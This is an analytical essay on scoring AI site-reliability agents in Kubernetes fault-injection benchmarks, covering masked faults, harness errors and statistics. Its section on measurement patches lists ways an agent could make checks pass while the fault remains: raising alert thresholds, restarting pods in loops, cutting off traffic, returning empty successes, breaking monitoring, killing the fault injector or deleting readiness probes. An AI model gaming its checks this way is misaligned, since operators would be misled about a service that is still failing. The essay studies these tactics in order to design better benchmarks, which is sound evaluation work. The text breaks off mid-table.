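Wang and colleagues verify every fault they inject because Kubernetes may hide it. For example, if they mark one of the four machines in their test cluster as off limits to new pods, the marking stays in place but causes no failure as long as another machine has room.

If a harness used this fault to test repairs and checked only whether the service worked, every agent would pass, including one that did nothing. A check of the machine's settings would show that the fault is still present. The fault can still cause problems later. For example, if a second fault used up the memory on the other machines, new pods would have nowhere to run.

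Other faults really do disappear, such as a killed pod that Kubernetes replaces, and the designer should leave these out of the test.

Verifying a fault before the run isn't enough on a live system, because the platform may recover while the agent is still investigating. No-action runs can reveal such a recovery if they last as long as the agent's run.

### Two faults on the same path

The wrong-port example becomes harder to score when the first fault hides a second. Suppose the harness changes the user service's port, as before, and also gives it a wrong password for its database. To log a user in, the application connects to the user service, which then logs in to the database to look up the account. With the wrong port, no request reaches the user service, so it never tries the password and its logs contain no sign of the second fault.

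The table shows the four possible states. The port probe connects to the user service in the same way as the rest of the application. The password probe logs in to the database directly with the password from the user service's configuration.

| Port | Password | Test login by a user | Port probe | Password probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Correct | Wrong | Fails | Passes | Fails |
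| Wrong | Correct | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Correct | Correct | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The test login fails in three of the four states. An agent that repairs only the port gets the same result as one that does nothing, so a harness with only this check records a failure despite a correct repair. The failed login correctly shows that users can't log in, which is true until both faults are gone, but it doesn't show which fault remains. The two probes together give a different result in each state.

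Al-Bataineh defines a partial repair as valid if it removes the faulty behaviour it targets, leaves earlier repairs intact, and does not make the remaining faults harder to find or fix. The repair doesn't have to make every test pass. By this standard, restoring the port is a valid repair even though every login still fails.

The probes should also work independently of each other. The example assumes that the user service logs in to its database only when a request arrives, but some programs log in at startup and exit if the login fails. In SREGym's Valkey problem, a bad database password similarly crashes a service. If the user service did the same, the port probe would fail even with the correct port, because nothing would be listening. The harness can avoid this error by also comparing the configured port numbers, which it can read while the program is down.

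### Newly visible faults

Suppose the agent restores the port six minutes after the injection. Logins now reach the user service, which tries the wrong password. Database errors appear in its logs for the first time, and a new alert may fire. A simple comparison of the system before and after the change would suggest that the agent broke the database connection.

A harness that treats the newly exposed database errors as damage would penalize the agent for correctly repairing the port. In agent-breakage, for example, a "regressed" condition on database errors would fail this agent. Comparing its run with a no-action run wouldn't correct the mistake, because the port stays wrong without a repair and the database errors never appear. A better comparison is a run in which the harness restores the port and leaves the password alone. If the same errors appear in that run, the agent didn't cause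 them.

The ground truth can also show that the agent didn't cause the wrong password, because the harness changed it before the agent started. In general, the harness should count a bad setting as damage only if the setting was correct before the agent's change and wrong afterwards. Measuring harm from the user's side also helps. In this example, every login fails both before and after the port repair, so the repair leaves users no worse off.

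An agent's own safety checks can make the same mistake. Stratus undoes any plan that raises its severity score. Suppose each active alert and each broken service target adds one point. With the wrong port, one alert is active and one service target is broken, so the severity is 2. After the agent restores the port, logins still fail and the user service sets off a second alert, which raises the severity to 3. Stratus would then undo the correct repair and hide the password fault again.

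A plan that repaired both faults would reduce the severity to 0, but the agent has little reason to suspect the password before the port works. Chen and colleagues don't describe a case like this. They tested Stratus on AIOpsLab and ITBench, which mostly inject one fault at a time, according to Clark and colleagues. The good results with undoing are therefore weak evidence of how well it works on systems with several faults.

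### Overlapping faults in SRE-Marathon

SRE-Marathon averages about six active faults at a time, so some masking is likely. Tian and colleagues acknowledge the risk but don't report how often it happens. Their recordings show which faults are active at each moment and which have a failing symptom check, so someone could use them to estimate how often masking occurs.

Masking can make agents look worse at repair than they are. If the check for a fault's symptom also depends on a second broken service, it keeps failing after a correct repair, and the agent gets no credit. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents usually reached the right service but applied a remedy that didn't fix it. They may well be right in most cases, but an unsuccessful remedy and a correct repair masked by another fault can produce the same record, so we can't distinguish them from the repair scores alone.

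A fault may also stay hidden until the orchestrator removes it. The agent then has no symptom to notice, but the fault still counts in the total. If the fault becomes visible before it is removed, the delay still lengthens the agent's detection time, because Tian and colleagues measure that time from the injection. A fault hidden for six minutes has a detection time of at least six minutes, however quickly the agent reacts afterwards.

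Overlapping faults also make it harder to label what the agent found. Tian and colleagues found that between 39% and 76% of alerts, depending on the application, could belong to more than one active fault. Agents that merge incidents lose credit because each incident can match only one fault. For example, Keep-agent leaves every incident open for the whole run, so a second fault on the same service joins the first fault's incident. Only one of the two can then count as found.

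The set of services affected by overlapping faults is also uncertain, because Tian and colleagues measured each fault's effects only while no other fault was active. Two faults together may affect services that neither affects alone. A useful action on one of those services would fall outside the recorded scope and receive no credit.

### A limit that matters only in combination

In SREGym's metastable problems, the limit on processor or memory use causes no error messages or failed traces, so an agent can find it only by inspecting the deployment's configuration. The limit causes harm only when combined with a bad application setting.

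A rough calculation with made-up capacities shows how the collapse in the hotel-booking problem can depend on both the retries and the limit. The retries can turn 3,000 requests a second into 93,000 attempts. Suppose the application can handle 100,000 attempts a second without the limit, which is enough to work through the retries and recover from a brief disturbance, but only 10,000 with it, so the retries keep it overloaded. If an engineer allows only one retry, there are at most 6,000 attempts a second, which the application can handle even with the limit.

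In Clark and colleagues' tests, agents found the bad setting but missed the limit because the limit caused no symptoms. Codex did find the limit in one run, but blamed the whole failure on it and dismissed the bad setting as a side effect. No agent identified both components in any run.

The agent that blamed a nonexistent network rule was working on another metastable problem, in which a setting makes every program clean up its memory too often. It also blamed only one service and never restarted the programs to clear the slowdown.

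The usual scoring error here is a wrong or incomplete label, which occurs because the agent finds one real component and stops. The repair check can also be too easy to pass, because the limit was presumably still in place after the runs in which agents only corrected the setting and restarted the application.

It is debatable whether the remaining limit is a defect. Resource limits are normal in Kubernetes, and in the calculation above the application works well with the limit once the retries are under control, but it has less room for the next surge in traffic. The ground truth should state whether the agent must raise the limit or may leave it alone. Al-Bataineh recommends a joint check for faults that cause a failure only together, since a test of either one alone may find nothing wrong.

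### Stopping at the first anomaly

Two faults can also distract an agent from each other when they are technically unrelated. One SREGym problem combines a wrong port with a monitoring pod that can't start. Clark and colleagues designed it to see whether agents prioritize the port, the only one of the two faults that affects users.

A check at the end of the run can't show which fault the agent repaired first. An agent that spends 20 minutes on the monitoring pod and then one minute on the port leaves the system in the same state as an agent that works in the opposite order, but its users wait 20 minutes longer. To measure priority, the harness has to record when each fault's probe first passes.

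A passing diagnosis doesn't show that the agent found both faults. One of the nine questions on SREGym's checklist is whether the diagnosis includes every component in the ground truth. An agent that names only the port should lose that point, but it still passes with 8/9 if the judge accepts the rest.

Agents often find only one problem because they stop looking once they have a plausible cause. Clark and colleagues observed that every agent they tested treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause, even when it was a brief disturbance the harness had added as noise. Noise reduced the diagnosis rate of every combination of agent and model by about 2 to 11 percentage points. In several cases the agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it as unrelated to the disturbance it was investigating. Clark and colleagues expect a human engineer would investigate several hypotheses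 at once, though they didn't test any engineers on these problems.

The first anomaly an agent finds may also have existed before the test. In the problem with the missing environment variable, Stratus blamed another deployment's low memory limit and Claude Code blamed the tracing system, and neither inspected the faulty frontend in any run. Clark and colleagues note that some applications already had low memory limits before fault injection.

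The harness correctly marks such a diagnosis wrong, because the low limit didn't cause the failure. But the limit is real, and an operations team might want to know about it, so blaming it is a different kind of mistake from inventing a network rule. Raising the limit can also hurt the agent's score, because Tian and colleagues count an action outside the affected scope of the reported incident as an intervention risk, even if the action does no harm.

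An existing defect can also make a good repair fail the check. Suppose a program with a low memory limit crashes during the test for reasons unrelated to the injected fault. The system then has two active faults, but the ground truth lists only one. An agent that repairs the listed fault may still fail the check because of the crash.

### Rules for tests with several faults

Testers should try each fault alone and then in the combinations the agent will face. For the port and the password, the harness can set up all four states in the table, run every probe in each state, and compare the results with the expected ones. Masking is likely if a symptom appears with one fault alone but disappears when the other is added, and synergy is likely if a failure appears only when both faults are present. Al-Bataineh suggests a similar method for programs, switching individual repairs on and off to see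 how the test results change. This should be easier with injected faults, because testers already know what the faults are and how to undo them.

SRE-Marathon has 317 faults for the Astronomy Shop, which make 50,086 pairs. Testing every pair on one cluster, at ten minutes each, would take almost a year. A seeded schedule largely determines in advance which faults will overlap, so testers can instead concentrate on overlapping pairs that affect the same requests.

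If a fault's artifact passes its check but the symptom remains, the harness should look for another active fault on the same path before it records a failure. In the two-fault example, it would mark the port as corrected, then rerun the test login once the password is fixed. If the login still fails, something else is wrong, and the port repair may not have worked.

The harness should run the probes for all active faults after every repair, not only at the end. The results show when a hidden fault becomes visible, so testers can measure the agent's reaction time from that moment. They also show whether a later change has undone an earlier repair. Testers should separately report any faults that never became visible, because an agent that missed them may have had no symptom to follow.

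Testers also need a list of the application's existing defects. Before injecting anything, they can run the probes and a few agents on the application and have a person check what they find. They should fix any defect that could cause a failure during the test and list the others in the ground truth. A diagnosis that names a listed defect would still earn no credit for the injected fault, but the results would show that the agent had found a real defect.

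Finally, the score should show how many faults the agent repaired and, separately, whether the service recovered. An agent that restores only the port has repaired one of two faults, but users still can't log in. A single score of 50% wouldn't show that the service is still failing, and a score of zero would give the agent no credit for the repair.

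## Can an agent pass by changing the measurement and leaving the fault?

A harness checks for a repair indirectly, through readings such as an error rate, an alert or a pod's status. A measurement patch is a change that makes a reading look healthy while the fault remains. If the fault is a wrong port, for example, an agent could raise the error rate at which the alert fires. The alert would clear, but users still couldn't log in.

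An honest temporary mitigation also leaves the fault in place, but it improves the service, and the agent reports that the fault is still there. Restarting a leaking program may give users 40 minutes of good service, while raising an alert threshold doesn't improve the service at all. The command alone doesn't show which kind of change the agent made, because a restart helps users if the program has a leak, but if the fault is a wrong port, it only produces new pods that report ready. The harness therefore has to compare the measurement with the service users get.

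This definition doesn't depend on intent, because a passing score is wrong whenever the fault is still there. Clark and colleagues discuss such cases as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the benchmark's infrastructure instead of solving the task. The term suggests a deliberate trick, but an agent may restart a pod because engineers often do, see the alert clear, and report success in good faith.

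### Restarting pods on ITBench

In the best-known example, Clark and colleagues claim that a script that restarts pods in a loop passes 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems (44%) without fixing the defect. ITBench's own agent solved 9.2% with GPT-4o, so the script would have done almost five times as well without a language model.

Clark and colleagues cite the paper on Stratus by Chen and colleagues, which supports a weaker claim. Chen and colleagues inspected the runs of Stratus, their own agent, and found that it solved eight problems by restarting the failing pods one by one. They didn't run a restart script. Stratus solved only one of the other ten problems.

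These runs were also much less orderly than a simple loop. Stratus took an average of 116 steps and 29 minutes per ITBench problem. In the eight problems, only about 15% of its mitigation actions deleted pods for Kubernetes to recreate. About 44% of its state-changing commands made changes that it easily detected and fixed later, such as a switch to an image that doesn't exist. When Chen and colleagues allowed only one attempt per problem, Stratus solved 2 of the 18. A script might well pass the same eight problems, but neither paper reports testing one.

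Chen and colleagues also give two explanations for why restarts work. One is that the injector doesn't recognize replacement pods, so a restart removes the fault. Even a direct check for the fault would then pass, because the agent has removed the fault rather than changed the measurement. The fault was too easy to remove, and the benchmark's designers need to make it persist.

The other explanation is that restarts clear the alerts, and ITBench judges success mainly by the absence of immediate alerts. If the fault survives, the restart is a measurement patch, and a check for the fault would catch it. Clark and colleagues' statement that the defect remains fits only this explanation. Each explanation may hold for some of the eight problems, so testers would have to inspect the system after a restart to know what to fix.

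Restarting a program can keep an alert from firing while the fault remains. Suppose a program works for 45 seconds after each start and then fails, and an alert fires only after a full minute of failures. If a script restarts the program every 90 seconds, each failure lasts only 45 seconds. The alert never fires, provided its rule measures errors over a few seconds at a time, but users still get errors half the time.

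Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work in practice, especially for persistent faults such as misconfigurations and hardware defects. The wrong port is a persistent fault.

An agent that finds the fault injector can also end a failure by stopping the injector. If the fault lasts only while the injector is running, requests then succeed and no damaged setting remains, so checks on the application can't distinguish this from a repair. The harness can hide the injector and also log whether it is still running. If the injector stops before the scheduled time, the harness shouldn't credit the agent with a repair.

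### Five ways to silence one alert

Suppose the 10% error alert from Tian and colleagues' SRE-Marathon monitors the social network with the wrong port. The alert counts only server errors (status codes 500 to 599). The network receives 1,000 requests a minute, and the 300 that need the user service fail. The error rate is 30%, so the alert fires.

The table shows five changes that would stop the alert. Only correcting the port is a repair.

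| Change | Why the alert stops | What users get | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port corrected | Errors fall to almost zero | Working logins | Test logins succeed and the port numbers match |
| Threshold raised to 50% | The 30% error rate is below the new threshold | 300 errors a minute | Apply the original 10% rule to the recorded requests |
| Traffic stopped | The alert requires a minimum request rate | No service | Compare the requests received with those the traffic generator tried to send |
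| Errors returned as empty successes | The status code changes from 500 to 200 | Blank pages | Log in as a known user and look for a known post |
| Monitoring down | The rule has no data | 300 errors a minute | Send test requests from outside the cluster and confirm that new readings still arrive |

An agent could stop the traffic by accident, for example by scaling the entry-point service down to zero copies to restart it and then running out of time. SRE-Marathon has an alert for too many requests but none for too few. Its alert for an unavailable deployment fires only if Kubernetes is supposed to be running copies and none are available, so a deployment set to zero copies wouldn't trigger it.

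An agent can also produce empty successes through a well-meant change, such as patching a service to return an empty list whenever a call fails. This is sensible for a shop's recommendations, because customers can still buy things without them, but it's useless for a login.

Checks that look only at status codes can't detect an agent that changes the measurement and leaves the fault. Chen and colleagues describe an AIOpsLab problem in which a service ran the wrong program. All its pods looked healthy, but 115 of the Stratus agent's 117 test requests failed. Stratus kept investigating and corrected the program, and none of the next 120 requests failed. The request check caught this fault because the failures had error codes. It accepts any success or redirect code, so it would presumably also have accepted blank pages returned with a success code.

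SRE-Marathon has an alert for a failure in part of the monitoring system, but only in one of its three applications. If the entire monitoring system failed, that alert would presumably stop working too. The harness therefore needs at least one check that doesn't depend on that system.

### Counting the harm to users

Raising an alert threshold doesn't affect SRE-Marathon's measure of harm, because Tian and colleagues calculate it from user traffic. They define service degradation as

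D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} × q(t) dt

Here e(t) is the share of requests that fail at time t, ℓ(t) is the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and q(t) is the request rate at the entry point. The sum can exceed 1 because a request can be slow and also fail, so the formula caps it at 1. D is roughly the number of requests that failed or were slow. The degradation level is the agent's D divided by the D of the no-action run.

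In Tian and colleagues' worked example, the service receives 10 requests a second. The affected share rises steadily from 0 to 20% over the first minute and falls back to 0 over the next. Affected requests peak at 2 a second and average 1 a second, so D is 120 over the two minutes. If D is 240 in the no-action run, the degradation level is 120/240 = 50%, so the agent halved the harm. If the agent's D were 300, the level would be 125%, and users would have been better off without the agent.

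Tian and colleagues don't discuss what happens if requests stop arriving. Under the formula, when q(t) is zero, the product is zero whatever the error rate, so a complete outage counts as no harm.

Suppose a service receives 10 requests a second and, with no agent, 20% of them fail for ten minutes. D is then 1,200. If an agent shuts down the entry point after one minute, only 120 requests have failed, so its degradation level is 10%, although nobody could use the service for the other nine minutes. This inference assumes that q(t) includes only requests that reach the entry point. If it also included failed connection attempts, they would count as harm.

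The formula could also penalize a good repair. Suppose a fault shuts down the entry point in the no-action run, so no requests get in and the run adds nothing to D. An agent that restores the entry point lets requests in again, and some of them fail because of other active faults. The agent's D is then higher than the no-action run's, even though more users are getting a working service.

Testers could correct this by counting missing requests as failures. They would add q₀(t) − q(t) to the quantity inside the integral, where q₀(t) is the rate at which users try to send requests. In the ten-minute example, this adds 5,400 missing requests to the 120 failed ones, and the degradation level rises from 10% to 460%. The traffic generator would have to keep sending at the planned rate, because if its simulated users wait for each reply before sending another request, an outage also reduces q₀(t).

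The published degradation levels are also noisy. The ORBIT agent never changed the system, so its level should have been 100%, but it was 92.8% with Kimi K2.5 and 98.6% with GPT-5.6 Luna. These differences almost certainly reflect variation between runs, so a reduction of about 7 percentage points isn't good evidence that an agent helped. The diagnosis method OpsMem with GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest level of any method, 77.4%, but no credited repairs. Each level depends on a single no-action recording, so testers would need several recordings to tell how much of these reductions was due to chance.

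### When the monitor is unreachable

Agent-breakage has an option to pass a condition when the harness can't reach the data, which could reward an agent that breaks the monitoring. Odmark and colleagues don't report that any agent benefited this way, but their scoring weights show what could happen.

Suppose a scenario uses error rates from Prometheus to judge both the repair and any regressions, with the option switched on for every condition. If an agent accidentally broke Prometheus and did nothing else, the harness would award it 0.30 for fixing the fault and presumably 0.20 for causing no regressions, a total of 0.50. An agent that did nothing would get 0.20. If the agent that broke Prometheus had also detected and diagnosed the fault correctly, it would get a perfect score with the fault still in place.

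The result also depends on how the monitoring fails. If the program that evaluates the conditions crashes, Odmark and colleagues classify the run as a framework error and exclude it from claims about the agent. This is reasonable when the harness caused the crash, but it benefits an agent that caused it. For example, if an agent repairs 10 of 20 faults and crashes that program in 5 of the other 10 runs, excluding those 5 runs raises its repair rate from 50% to 67%.

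A safer rule would allow the option only if the data source was unreachable before the agent started. If the source becomes unreachable during the run, the harness should record the result as unknown and log the cause. Testers should also publish the number of excluded runs for each agent.

### When the check is the fault

A ban on changing checks, the obvious defence, would also block the right fix when the check itself is broken. Kubernetes repeats a test called a readiness probe on each pod to decide whether to send it traffic. If the probe tests the wrong port, Kubernetes sends no requests to a healthy program, and users see an outage. The catalogue in Tian and colleagues' SRE-Marathon includes a readiness probe that can't pass, and the right fix is to edit the probe.

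Odmark and colleagues test agent-breakage's agent on a similar fault. Without reports of past incidents, it averaged 0.889 over 20 runs. A run can score at most 0.70 if the fault remains, so the agent must have met the conditions for a fix in at least 13 runs. Another of their scenarios has a faulty liveness probe, the test Kubernetes uses to decide whether to restart a container.

SRE-Marathon bans agents from editing the benchmark's rules, but doesn't extend the ban to the application's own checks. Agents have a tool that can change a field of a deployment, and Kubernetes stores the readiness probe's settings in the deployment.

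An agent with permission to edit a readiness probe can also disable it. Suppose the program listens on port 9090 and the probe tests port 9999. Changing the probe to 9090 repairs the fault. Deleting the probe also restores traffic, but if the program later hangs, Kubernetes will keep sending users to it. Under SRE-Marathon's rule, the deletion would probably count as a repair, because the symptom disappears and doesn't return. "Mitigation" would be more accurate, since the deletion restores service but removes a protection.

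Deleting the probe is worse if it had detected a real fault. Suppose the probe fails because the program can't reach its database. Deleting it is then a measurement patch, because the program still can't reach the database. Kubernetes marks the pod ready and sends it user requests, which fail.

To tell a corrected readiness probe from a disabled one, a harness can check that the pod is ready while the program works, then make one copy of the program stop responding and confirm that Kubernetes marks that copy's pod as not ready. A pod without a readiness probe, or with one that always passes, would stay ready. The test disturbs the application, so the harness should run it last.

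### Defences and their costs

Tian and colleagues freeze all 44 of SRE-Marathon's alert rules for each release of the benchmark, which prevents an agent from raising a threshold. But a fault too small to trigger any rule raises no alert, as happened with one of their pilot faults, and agents can't add a rule to catch it. Tian and colleagues would like a later version to let agents extend the monitoring, without counting the agents' own alerts in the score. Frozen rules also make it impossible to test whether an agent can correct a bad alert, which is part of an engineer's job.

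Test requests sent from outside the agent's control can detect blank pages and broken monitoring. Clark and colleagues partly follow this approach, since SREGym's mitigation oracles examine the live system rather than its alerts. Someone has to write requests for each application, with answers the harness can verify, and update them when the application changes. The requests also test only the parts of the application they pass through. If an agent moves a service to a new address and updates everything that uses it, a test request sent to the old address would wrongly fail.

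If an agent patches the measurement but leaves the wrong value in place, checks on the artifact will catch it. The checks' main limits are that they may reject a fix nobody foresaw and that they don't help if a restart removes the injected fault.

An agent that shuts users out could pass unless the harness requires the application to receive a minimum amount of traffic, such as 95% of what was planned. This rule needs to be separate from the minimum in SRE-Marathon's alert, which is probably there to avoid false alarms when traffic is low. At five requests a minute, for instance, a single failure produces an error rate of 20%.

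Such a rule could penalize a sensible mitigation, because engineers sometimes reject some requests to keep an overloaded service running for everyone else. This may be the quickest way to stop a retry storm. The harness could allow it during the incident, count the rejected requests as harm, and require full traffic only in the final check.

A script that restarts every failing pod, waits, and repeats until time runs out is a cheap baseline because it doesn't call a language model. If the script passes a problem, testers should check whether the fault is still there. If the fault remains, the oracle needs a stricter check. If the fault is gone, testers have to decide whether a restart would also work in a real incident. If it would, they should keep the problem and publish the script's result beside the agents' results.

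SRE-Marathon's closest equivalent is Runbook, Tian and colleagues' rule-based baseline. It rolls a service back after error or latency alerts, adds copies when a deployment is unavailable, and restarts pods after most other alerts. Its repair rate of 2.4% was the highest of any method, but its degradation level was 111%, so users were slightly worse off than in the no-action run. The low repair rate suggests that simple scripted actions don't easily pass SRE-Marathon's repair check, although repairs were hard for every method because each fault was short-lived. Runbook also mixes three remedies, so its result doesn't show what restarts alone would achieve.

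A restart baseline would be especially useful for SREGym, because the agents Clark and colleagues tested often repaired the system after a wrong diagnosis. Running a restart script on the same 90 problems would show how many of those repairs required no diagnosis.

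## How can the harness itself mislead?

A low score can mean that either the agent or the harness failed. The injector may not have applied the fault, the detector (the program that checks whether the conditions for a repair are met) may have crashed, or the cluster may have been unhealthy before the test began. Harness mistakes can also raise a score, and testers are less likely to investigate when that happens.

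### Harness errors and agent errors

Odmark and colleagues distinguish framework errors from reasoning errors. In a framework error, part of the harness fails, such as when the injector crashes or a tool call goes to the wrong place, so the run doesn't fairly test the agent. In a reasoning error, the harness works but the agent picks the wrong cause, applies a fix that doesn't help, causes new damage or runs out of time. Agent-breakage excludes runs with framework errors from its agent results and lists them in a separate report on the harness's health.

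The harness should assign this label from its own logs. Odmark and colleagues don't specify whether the agent can also choose it from the list of categories in its prompt. If it can, the agent could use the label to remove its own failures from the results.

A tool can also fail silently, without the trace a crash leaves. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) changed AIOpsLab so that one telemetry tool returned empty text without an error message. A simple agent's success rate fell from 22.2% to 11.1% at locating faults and from 50% to 40% at detecting them. From the scores alone, the agent would seem weaker. A harness can catch this failure by calling each tool on the healthy application before the test, when the output shouldn't be empty.

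The RIVA paper's own agent, also called RIVA, consults two different tools before it reaches a conclusion. Its average success rate was 50.0% with a broken tool and 43.8% with working ones. A broken tool shouldn't help, so unless the two averages cover different tasks, the difference is probably due to chance. If so, chance may also explain part of the simple agent's decline.

Testers can prevent some harness errors. Tian and colleagues preload all images on their single-machine cluster so a slow download can't disturb a run. They also keep that cluster's own database in memory, because slow disk writes made Kubernetes' control programs unstable. On the larger cluster, they turn off automatic upgrades.

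### Why a rule for discarding runs comes first

Testers need to set the rules for discarding runs before they see any results. Suppose an agent repairs the system in 60 of 100 runs, and the harness has a harmless glitch in 10% of both the successes and the failures. A tester who investigates only the 40 failures finds and discards the four with glitches. The repair rate rises to 60 out of 96, or 62.5%, although the agent hasn't changed. If the tester does this only for a favourite agent, that agent gains 2.5 percentage points over its competitors.

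A fair rule for discarding runs lists the events that invalidate a run and applies to successes and failures alike. For example, the harness could discard and repeat a run if the application failed its health check before the injection, the log doesn't confirm the fault, or the detector crashed for a reason unrelated to the agent.

If testers can't repeat the discarded runs, they can publish the range of possible results. Suppose the harness discards 10 of 100 runs and the agent repairs 60 of the other 90. Counting only those 90 runs gives a repair rate of 67%, but the rate for all 100 could have been anywhere from 60% to 70%.

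If a run times out while the harness is working, the timeout counts as the agent's failure. Clark and colleagues include timed-out runs in their average times because averaging only successful runs would make an agent that often times out look faster than it is. Tian and colleagues calculate the median time for each stage only from the faults that reached it, which can make a later stage appear to finish before an earlier one. With Kimi K2.5, RAG, a method that makes one model call per turn, had a median of 200 seconds to detect a fault and 68 seconds to locate one. It can't have located faults before detecting them, so the two medians must cover different sets of faults.

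### Does reading old incident reports help?

Odmark and colleagues used agent-breakage to test whether an agent improves when it can read reports of past incidents. The strong version of their hypothesis was that the agent keeps improving as its collection of reports grows. They tested it on their own agent, Emily, which had been running a production cluster for six months.

The experiment compares two groups of runs that differ only in how text is converted into numbers. In the first group, a language model converts the new incident and every stored report into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The agent receives the reports whose numbers are closest to the incident's, up to a maximum distance. In the control group, a simple formula produces numbers unrelated to meaning, so no report falls within the maximum distance and the agent receives none.

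Each of the two arms had 20 runs on each of three scenarios, for 120 runs in total. The table shows the average scores on agent-breakage's 0-to-1 scale.

| Scenario | With reports | Without reports | Difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key in stored credentials | 0.863 | 0.805 | +0.058 | Yes |
| Processor limit too low | 0.682 | 0.592 | +0.091 | No |
| Misconfigured readiness probe | 0.858 | 0.889 | −0.032 | No |
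| All three pooled | 0.801 | 0.762 | +0.039 | No |

A difference is significant here if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The pooled effect of +3.9 percentage points on the combined score isn't significant with 60 runs per arm. The 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the reports may have done slight harm or been quite useful.

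Before the runs, Odmark and colleagues wrote down what they would do for each possible result. They would continue as planned if at least two scenarios showed a significant benefit, release a limited version if the result was mixed, and invest elsewhere if the pooled effect was null or negative. They classified the result as mixed, but their definition of "mixed" required the other two scenarios to lean positive, and one leaned negative. A pooled effect that isn't significant could also count as null, so writing the rule in advance limited their choices but still left room for judgement.

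The number of past reports the agent could draw on varied across another 360 runs. Reports helped with the missing key even when the agent had only the five closest. They seemed to hurt slightly with the processor limit, probably because most retrieved reports were about memory limits. Those reports use similar words but describe a different fault, and the agent copied their remedy.

### The three errors in the study

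The first error was in the database index that finds similar reports. The index saves time by searching only part of the collection, but with few reports stored, it sometimes returned zero to three when dozens should have matched. Some runs in the first arm were therefore control runs without anyone knowing. Odmark and colleagues noticed because their measure of whether the agent had used old reports varied implausibly between nearly identical runs, and they replaced the index.

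The second error was an apparent 19% improvement in production. An earlier analysis compared incidents where the agent found relevant reports with incidents where it found none. But relevant reports exist mainly for familiar problems. Suppose an agent solves 80% of familiar incidents and 61% of new ones, whether or not it reads anything. The comparison would show a 19-point benefit even though the reports didn't help. Using a control arm avoids this selection effect because both arms face the same faults.

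The effect was 19% over a month of production incidents and 3.9 points in the controlled test, which used three injected faults. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because the reports may have been more useful in production.

The third error came from small samples. With three runs per arm, reports seemed to improve the scores in the three scenarios by 0.11, 0.17 and 0.14. With 20 runs, the average effect was less than a third as large. In the processor-limit scenario, the effect fell from +0.17 to +0.091, then became slightly negative (−0.031) with 40 runs. In another scenario, where a service was scaled down to zero copies, an apparent gain of 0.41 fell to 0.003. The early gain had appeared because the first three control runs happened to time out.

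Chance should make small samples underestimate an effect about as often as they overestimate it. The early estimates were probably all overestimates because researchers tend to follow up promising results.

Odmark and colleagues evaluate their own framework with their own agent, and they present these three corrections as the best evidence that the framework works. They credit its instruments for the corrections, not the analysts' diligence. This is fair for the database index, but a person had to decide to add a control arm and order more runs. A list of caught errors also can't show how many the framework missed.

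They have released the code, and they expect other researchers to get averages within 5 percentage points of theirs. This tolerance is larger than the pooled effect, so a replication could meet it and find no benefit. Their scripts also run each arm as a separate batch of about five hours. Alternating between the arms would be safer, because a change in the cluster or the model provider's service between batches could look like an effect of the reports.

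### Correcting the scorer after the runs

Testers sometimes discover a mistake in the scorer after the runs are over. For example, the wrong-port check might accept only port 9090 and reject a workaround that restores service. Suppose agent A passes 60 of 100 runs under this check and agent B passes 62. With a corrected check, A passes 66 and B passes 63, so A now ranks above B.

The testers should give the corrected scorer a new version number, rescore every arm and baseline from stored evidence, and publish both sets of results with the reason for the change. If they noticed the mistake while examining arm A's failures and rescored only that arm, they would give it an unfair advantage.

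Testers who audit only failed runs can find scores that were too low, but they will miss any runs that the scorer wrongly passed, so they should also audit a random sample of successes. Agent-breakage's partial credit for closely related diagnoses seems to have come from an audit of failed runs.

In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues save each run as a sealed recording. It contains the injected faults, alerts, telemetry, agent reports, tool calls, completed actions and measurements of the service that users received. A program calculates every score from this recording, so testers can apply a corrected scorer to old runs without paying for new ones.

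Testers can't get data from a recording if nobody collected it. For example, to correct SRE-Marathon's measure of harm so that it counts missing requests, they would need the rate at which users tried to send requests. If the recording contains only the requests that arrived, testers have to run the test again. They also need new runs after changing an alert rule or a tool, because the agent might have acted differently.

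A harness that saves only "passed" or "failed" makes a run harder to rescore. SREGym's repair check examines the live system, which changes as soon as clean-up begins. A later scorer can therefore reuse the individual readings, such as port numbers and replies to test requests, only if the harness stored them.

One bug in a harness can hide another. Suppose a harness sends its test logins to the wrong address, so it never gets a reply and marks every repair as failed. A second bug makes it count any reply as a success, even an error page. When a tester corrects the address, the application replies to every login and every run passes, including runs in which the agent did nothing. A tester who reran only a correct repair would see it pass and conclude that the harness works. Testers therefore need to rerun both known-good and known-bad repairs after every change to the harness.

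### How much a score can vary by chance

Even a harness without bugs gives an uncertain score, because it tests only a sample of possible problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set. If an agent solves a share p of n independent problems, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

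SREGym has 90 problems, including a group of 13 that cover new kinds of failure. A success rate of 60% on all 90 would have a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/90) = 0.052, so the 95% interval is about ±10 points, or 50% to 70%. For a success rate of 30% on the group of 13, the interval is about ±25 points, or 5% to 55%. Clark and colleagues answer "yes" to a conference checklist question about error bars but publish none, though others can calculate them from the published results for each problem.

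The formula is only a rough guide for 13 problems. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of interval for small benchmarks, and the interval clearly fails at the extremes. If an agent solves none of 13 problems, the formula gives 0% ± 0, as though the agent could never solve one. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to about 23%.

An interval of ±5 points around a 60% success rate would take about 370 independent problems. Comparing two agents takes fewer if both attempt the same problems, because the same problems tend to be hard for both. If each agent's success rate has an interval of ±10 points, the interval for the difference between them is about ±14 points when they attempt different problems. It shrinks to about ±10 when they attempt the same problems and their results have a correlation of 0.5.

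### Repeated runs are not new problems

SREGym's 270 results per agent come from three runs of each problem, so they provide less information than results from 270 different problems. An agent that lacks knowledge of how disks fail will probably fail the disk problem all three times, and the second and third failures add little information.

Running each problem several times reduces the uncertainty from the agent's luck, but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. The table shows the 95% interval for 90 problems, calculated from an example by Miller in which the agent's chances of solving each problem are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

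| Runs per problem | Correct interval | Interval if every run counts as a new problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±10.3 points | ±10.3 points |
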